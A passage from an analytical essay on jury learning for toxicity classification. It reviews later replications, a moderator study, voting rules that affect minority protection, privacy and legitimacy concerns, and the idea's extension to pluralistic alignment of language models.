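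The other likely explanation is that Fleisig and colleagues wrote each annotator's ID into the text, as a string of characters with no meaning to a language model. Jury learning instead gives each annotator an embedding. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that their model couldn't make good use of the IDs, and the table supports this. Adding IDs raised the error from 0.88 to 0.92, while a model that ignored them would have stayed at 0.88. The result is therefore better evidence about that model than about whether identity matters.

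However, *Beyond Demographics* also wrote IDs as text, and they worked very well. Its model, Llama 3 8B, is about 65 times the size of the RoBERTa model. It also had an easier task, with at most 1,481 annotators in a dataset and an average of at least 41 labels from each, compared with some 17,000 annotators and about 20 labels each. Written IDs may fail only when a small model has to learn about many annotators from few labels each, but none of these studies varied those factors one at a time.

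Fleisig and colleagues also automated the choice of whose ratings to predict, which jury learning leaves to the practitioner's rules. A second model identifies the group that a comment targets, and the first then predicts how annotators from that group would rate it. For these annotators, the mean absolute error fell from 0.89 to 0.73 on individual ratings and from 0.76 to 0.59 on the group's average. On 100 comments that the team labelled by hand, the second model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time. A platform that used it to choose jurors would therefore sometimes choose the wrong ones.

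### Rebuilding jury learning on other data

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer text model and compared it with five other methods, including one of their own. They used the toxicity data from the 2022 paper and four other datasets, which covered the safety of chatbot replies, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, and doctors' communication with patients. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, so it works on tasks other than toxicity, but it did much worse on the original toxicity data.

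Xu and colleagues gave it extra tuning there when it underperformed, so a lack of tuning doesn't seem to be the reason. But their version had five cross layers instead of the original's three. According to their appendix, it had 0.49 million trainable parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), about a fifth of the 2.47 million in their own method.

The split between training and test data may matter more. Only 40% of annotators appeared in both sets on the toxicity data, compared with 85% to 92% on the other four datasets. The rebuilt model gave every annotator missing from the training data the same default embedding, a random list of numbers. In the 2022 paper, most of the improvement came from modeling individual annotators, so jury learning should perform much worse on a test with many new ones.

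This explanation is an inference, and there are reasons to doubt it. Xu and colleagues' method also used annotator embeddings and was tested on the same annotators missing from the training data, yet it had the lowest error on the toxicity data for every demographic group. The 40% figure is also puzzling. Most annotators had rated 20 comments, so a random split of the comments would have put almost everyone in the test data into the training data too. The figure must depend on how the team built the split or counted the overlap.

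The failure also looks milder for whole juries. When Xu and colleagues averaged the predictions for each comment's annotators, as a jury does, they reported in their appendix that their method performed only about as well as the other leading methods on toxicity. Poor predictions for individuals can still give a reasonable average if the errors cancel, but a moderator who inspects a jury's members would see the poor predictions.

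### Grouping by agreement, and asking a language model

If demographics poorly predict how a person rates, a practitioner could group annotators by their ratings instead. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, did this for sentiment, emotion and hate speech, using 40 datasets in 18 languages. They measured how often each pair of annotators agreed on texts both had labelled, correcting for chance. They then grouped annotators who agreed into clusters, usually three, and took the majority label within each. Finally, they trained models to predict the clusters' labels and combined the predictions by vote.

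Fifteen of the datasets allowed a comparison between training one model per cluster of annotators and training one per annotator. The cluster models did better on 11 of the 15, and they also beat majority-vote training on 11. On sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin, macro F1 was 51.4 with cluster models, 24.0 with individual models and 23.5 with majority-vote labels. On hate speech in Tigrinya, cluster models came last, scoring 64.0, against 71.4 for individual models and 67.8 for majority-vote labels. Belay and colleagues attribute much of the benefit of clustering to pooling annotators' labels. One of the eleven Nigerian Pidgin annotators supplied 7,982 labels, but another supplied only 676, too few to train a good model of that person.

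They scored every method against majority-vote labels, though, so the results show that clusters help recover the majority's answer, but not that they predict how a dissenting juror would vote. The method would also be hard to apply to the toxicity data. With 17,280 annotators and five ratings per comment, fewer than 1% of pairs of annotators can have rated even one comment in common, so the agreement between two annotators can rarely be measured. A moderator who wanted mothers on a jury would also have to find out which clusters the mothers were in.

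Models built on demographic groups can have too little data on some groups. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation* (2026) models how ratings differ between racial groups, taking into account whom a post targets. On one of its datasets, it leaves out Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators because too few of their ratings covered posts about each target group.

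A language model can be prompted to answer as a member of any group, however small. Xu and colleagues gave four models demographic profiles and asked each for a short explanation and a rating. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, had a mean absolute error of 0.927 on the toxicity data, compared with 1.045 for always guessing the dataset's average rating. It did worse than that guess on politeness (0.933 against 0.846) and on doctors' communication (1.015 against 0.873). In general, it was no less accurate for small groups than for large ones.

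These models are well behind the best of late 2026, and newer ones may do better. But a low error wouldn't by itself show that a model can predict a group's views, because the model could be using only the comment and ignoring the profile. *Beyond Demographics* tested for this by comparing Llama 3's ratings with and without the demographic details. When the model had no further training, adding the details improved its predictions in some cases but not others.

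## Does choosing the jury protect minorities?

Accurately predicting jurors' labels helps a minority only if practitioners put its members on juries and including them changes decisions. Gordon and colleagues examined both conditions by asking moderators of online communities to choose juries.

### What moderators did with twelve seats

The study surveyed 18 moderators. Seventeen moderated on Discord and five on Reddit, including some who did both. Each earned $40 for a survey about "YourPlatform", an invented social network that was deciding between an ordinary classifier and jury learning. After reading sample comments from the toxicity dataset, each moderator filled a jury's twelve seats by choosing the jurors' gender, race and political affiliation. Two misread the "Other" option, so the analysis covers 16 juries.

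Gordon and colleagues compared the moderators' juries with the implicit jury, the mix of annotators in the dataset, which was 74% White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times the implicit jury's share of non-White jurors, or about nine seats in twelve. They also had 31.5 times its share of non-binary jurors, but the implicit jury had almost no non-binary jurors. In the part of the dataset that Orlikowski's team used in 2023, 23 of 5,002 annotators were non-binary. If the proportion is similar in the whole dataset, non-binary jurors held fewer than two seats in twelve on the moderators' juries. The shares of women and men both fell, even though Gordon and colleagues' own example of a good toxicity jury features women prominently.

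Thirteen of the 16 moderators said they wanted diversity or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments attacked. Filling out a form that assigns jury seats by race, gender and politics tends to encourage such answers, and the moderators were not accountable to real users. They might choose differently for a community they run.

The baseline classifier was less accurate for the kinds of juror the moderators picked. Its mean absolute error was 1.05 for these jurors, compared with 0.90 for annotators in general. Jury learning had almost the same error for both groups, 0.62 for these jurors and 0.61 for everyone.

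On average, 13.6% of the juries' decisions differed from the baseline's. Pairs of annotators disagreed about the flipped comments 46.4% of the time, against 37.2% for comments that didn't flip. But Jury Learning didn't test whether the new decisions were better, for instance by asking the people the comments attacked. It also doesn't report which way the decisions flipped, so the 13.6% figure doesn't show that minorities were better protected.

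The 14% figure also reflects two changes, because the juries ran on the new model and their decisions were compared with the old model's. Even with the same ten people as jurors, the two models had different errors (0.27 and 0.41), so some decisions would probably have flipped without any change in who was judging. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the implicit jury and once with the moderator's, and count the decisions that differ. In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on data labelling, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) attribute the whole 14% to the change in jury composition, which the jury learning study can't support.

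### Outvoted inside the jury

A diverse jury can still leave each minority with very few votes. The moderators' juries included 5.7 of the form's seven racial categories on average. The nine non-White seats were spread over four or five groups, so a typical group had about two. Gordon and colleagues' hypothetical news site gives more seats, four of the twelve, to the group that a story concerns, but those four jurors are still outvoted if the other eight disagree with them.

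Gordon and colleagues note that governments use structures such as a second legislative chamber to guard against a tyranny of the majority, so that one majority can't decide alone. Jury learning lets practitioners control how the majority forms but doesn't limit what it can decide. A practitioner could add a limit by running two juries, one general and one drawn from the group the comment targets, and removing the comment if either jury found it toxic.

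Averaging the ratings instead of counting votes can save them, if they object strongly enough. Suppose the four targeted jurors rate a comment 3 and the other eight rate it 0.2. They lose the vote, but the average is

$$\frac{4 \times 3 + 8 \times 0.2}{12} = 1.13,$$

which is above the cut-off of 1, so the comment counts as toxic. If the four rate it 2 instead, the average is 0.8 and they lose under both rules. They need to average at least 2.6 to prevail.

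Other rules favour them more. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the generalised Gini welfare function, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives the most weight to the worst off. As an illustration, give the juror who objects most a weight of 12, the next a weight of 11, and so on down to 1, then divide by the total of 78:

| Rating from the four targeted jurors (the other eight give 0.2) | Majority vote | Plain average | Weighted average |
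|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Not toxic, 8 to 4 | 1.13, toxic | 1.71, toxic |
| 2 | Not toxic, 8 to 4 | 0.80, not toxic | 1.17, toxic |

But averaging helps any minority that objects strongly, whatever its reasons, so a rule that protects a minority from attack can also make it easier to silence. If a gay teenager posts about a first date and four jurors who disapprove of homosexuality rate the post 3, the average is again 1.13 and the post comes down, whereas a majority vote would have kept it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which adapts the jury idea to language models, warns that majoritarian rules risk a tyranny of the majority and that utilitarian rules, which add up everyone's preferences, risk giving fanatics too much influence.

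Members of a minority also disagree with each other. If 30% of the Black women in a jury pool would call a comment toxic, only about 4% of twelve-person juries drawn from that pool would have a majority for "toxic", and another 8% would be tied. The median jury would therefore return "not toxic", and the 30% would be outvoted again, this time by members of their own group. An automated system that uses only the verdict would miss this disagreement.

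### Who picks the jurors?

This protection depends on the moderator who chooses the jurors. Fleisig and colleagues object that the moderator may not recognise whom a comment targets, or may choose jurors who confirm the moderator's own view. For example, a moderator who doesn't know that a phrase is a coded insult won't think to include the people it insults. Fleisig and colleagues instead use software to identify the target. This doesn't depend on the moderator's preferences, but the software also makes mistakes.

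Gordon and colleagues accept much of this. They say that a practitioner could deliberately exclude a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They claim that the method helps when the person using it is well-intentioned. The moderator study is weak evidence that such people exist. At least 12 of the 18 participants were White, yet the participants gave White jurors only about a quarter of the seats, though they had nothing to lose by giving seats to other groups.

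Jury Learning proposes three safeguards: letting the community help choose the jury, publishing the jury's composition, and opening the interface to the public so that anyone can see how other juries would decide. It compares the resulting debate to a Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case argues that the other side removed a juror on impermissible grounds. But a court has a judge who can uphold the challenge, while a platform would be ruling on its own jury unless it set up an independent body. A minority with no seats could learn this from the published composition, but publication alone wouldn't add anyone from that minority to the jury.

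A chosen jury might be entitled to decide because its members know something the platform doesn't, such as whether a word is a slur, or because they have a right to settle the matter on other people's behalf. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates these two grounds for annotators who rate language models' answers. In Coyne's view, annotators have a right to decide only if they are a random or representative sample of the general population, and probably only if the developer also agrees to be bound by their judgments.

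The moderators' juries were about three-quarters non-White, so they would fail that test as representatives of the US population. Their verdicts could still be evidence about which comments do harm. It seems reasonable for a jury to represent the people a comment affects rather than the population at large, but someone then has to decide who is affected, which gives the power to choose back to the practitioner.

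### Members of a group, and what they know

If jurors are chosen for their knowledge, the practitioner needs to find people who have it. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, draw on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy. It holds that marginalised people are often better placed to recognise the oppression they face, but that they gain this insight by reflecting on and resisting it together. Members of the group are therefore more likely to have the insight, but not certain to. Adding annotators from the group may miss what its most knowledgeable members would notice, while leaving everyone confident that the group has been heard.

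Fazelpour and Fleisher list jury learning among promising methods and don't aim this criticism at it, but the criticism applies. A juror sheet that asks for a Black woman could be filled by someone who has spent years organising against racist abuse or by someone who has given it little thought. A practitioner can choose better by reading annotators' past labels and seating particular people. The toxicity dataset also records whether someone has been a target of toxic content, which is closer to relevant experience than race or gender is. Fazelpour and Fleisher would also work with community leaders and advocacy groups, but that means recruiting new annotators, and jury learning was meant to get more use out of existing datasets.

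They also argue that much of the value of disagreement comes from people giving each other reasons, which they can't do when they vote separately. This applies even more clearly to predicted votes. Suppose one juror in twelve recognises a string of numbers as a neo-Nazi code. In a jury room she could explain it, and the other eleven might change their minds. In jury learning, the model predicts a high toxicity rating from her and low ratings from the others, so she is outvoted 11 to 1.

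Gordon and colleagues point out that deliberation has problems too, such as pushing groups towards extreme positions, but leaving it out doesn't help the juror who knows the code. Fazelpour and Fleisher suggest asking annotators to justify their labels, so that a well-founded minority view could carry more weight. *Plurals* (2024) builds on jury learning and adds deliberation, but between language models, which can exchange arguments without anyone from the minority having supplied one.

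### Privacy and blame

Jury learning requires sensitive information about annotators, such as their sexuality, linked to everything each person labelled. Gordon and colleagues warn that an attacker might recover this information or match it with other records. The risk is greatest for small groups, because a rare combination of traits can identify one person. Fleisig and colleagues add that members of a seriously persecuted group may be unable to identify themselves safely, so the people who most need seats on the jury may be missing from the dataset.

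Two of the proposed remedies conflict with other parts of the method. Opening the interface to the public would make the jury accountable, but it shows each juror's background and actual labels, so a platform would have to hide some of the information that lets people inspect a jury. Gordon and colleagues also mention differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its data. Most of jury learning's gain in accuracy came from learning about individual annotators, and strong privacy protection would probably reduce that gain. Asking fewer or less intrusive questions is easier. Fleisig and colleagues suggest replacing some demographic questions with questions about people's online habits, although a practitioner could then be less sure that a juror belongs to the group whose seat they fill.

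Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that supplying labels can also burden minorities unduly if the resulting system doesn't serve them better in return. They also point to earlier criticism that including people in a dataset can forestall demands for more radical change. For example, a platform could publish the makeup of a diverse jury and avoid the question of whether software should remove such comments at all. Gordon and colleagues say they are writing about cases where improving the AI is better than removing it, and they don't expect their method to upset existing power structures.

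A jury could also help a platform escape blame. If users object to a removal, the company can say that a jury of their peers decided, even though the company chose the seats, the voting rule and the cut-off. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say the organisation remains responsible, but they leave the platform to decide who composes the jury, which comments go to it, and what happens when a human moderator disagrees.

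### Would users accept the verdict?

A jury might at least make an unwelcome decision easier to accept. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi et al., 2022) tested this with 93 American Facebook users. Each participant saw four disputed posts and a randomly assigned decision to remove each post or leave it up. The researchers attributed one decision each to a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel and a jury of Facebook users. Participants then rated each process on satisfaction, trust, fairness and whether Facebook should use it.

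On a scale with a range of 20 points, expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 higher than algorithms, although the team had expected juries to score higher than experts. Juries and algorithms did not differ significantly. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would impose their own views, and 26% thought jurors would be vetted too loosely. Whether people agreed with the decision made a difference of up to 7.4 points, far more than who had made it.

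Those juries were supposed to consist of people rather than predictions, so users might see jury learning as a jury, an algorithm or neither. Only 3% of participants were Black, about three people, so the survey can't show whether minorities see juries differently from others. Still, the result is discouraging for a platform that hopes a jury will win over people who disagree with a decision. Jury learning changes decisions mainly on disputed comments, where many people will dislike the outcome either way.

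Jury learning is more promising on the worry about vetting, because it lets a platform choose jurors carefully and show users how it chose them. Pan and colleagues suggest that human juries include an expert to guide discussion. Jury learning could also include experts if they had labelled the data, but its jurors don't discuss cases, so each expert would only add one more vote.

### From comments to language models

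The idea has since spread beyond comment moderation. Gordon (2023), in *Human-AI interaction under societal disagreement*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford, paired jury learning with the earlier work on how test scores hide disagreement, and extended the question of whose labels to follow to poster design and medical treatment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* then turned the jury into a way of testing language models. Each juror $j_i$ becomes a function that scores the model's response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and a welfare function $w$ combines the scores:

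$$w(x,y) = w\big(j_1(x,y), \dots, j_n(x,y)\big).$$

Developers can then train a model to produce responses that score highly. This makes the choice of voting rule explicit, whereas a practitioner using jury learning might keep the default without noticing that it determines whose views prevail. The roadmap leaves open who should sit on the jury and how to estimate what each juror wants.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a working version that represents each juror by a reward model, which scores responses according to one person's preferences. The jurors rank several candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. If every candidate response ignores a minority's concerns, no ranking can help that minority, so the proposal calls for varied candidates. It also suggests choosing juries that satisfy "justified representation", a condition that guarantees a voice to every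 sufficiently large group. That would be a stronger guarantee than jury learning offers, but it would not cover groups below the size threshold. The first version instead draws jurors at random, in equal numbers from different time periods.

The language-model version has also drawn criticism for its name. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that courts want any competent jury to reach the same decision, while "jury pluralism" collects the preferences of people who are included because their preferences matter. Jury learning resembles a court in that its repeated draws check whether other jurors of the same kinds would agree. But the practitioner chooses the jury's composition because a different one might decide otherwise, so a minority's protection depends on a choice that courts try to keep from affecting the decision.
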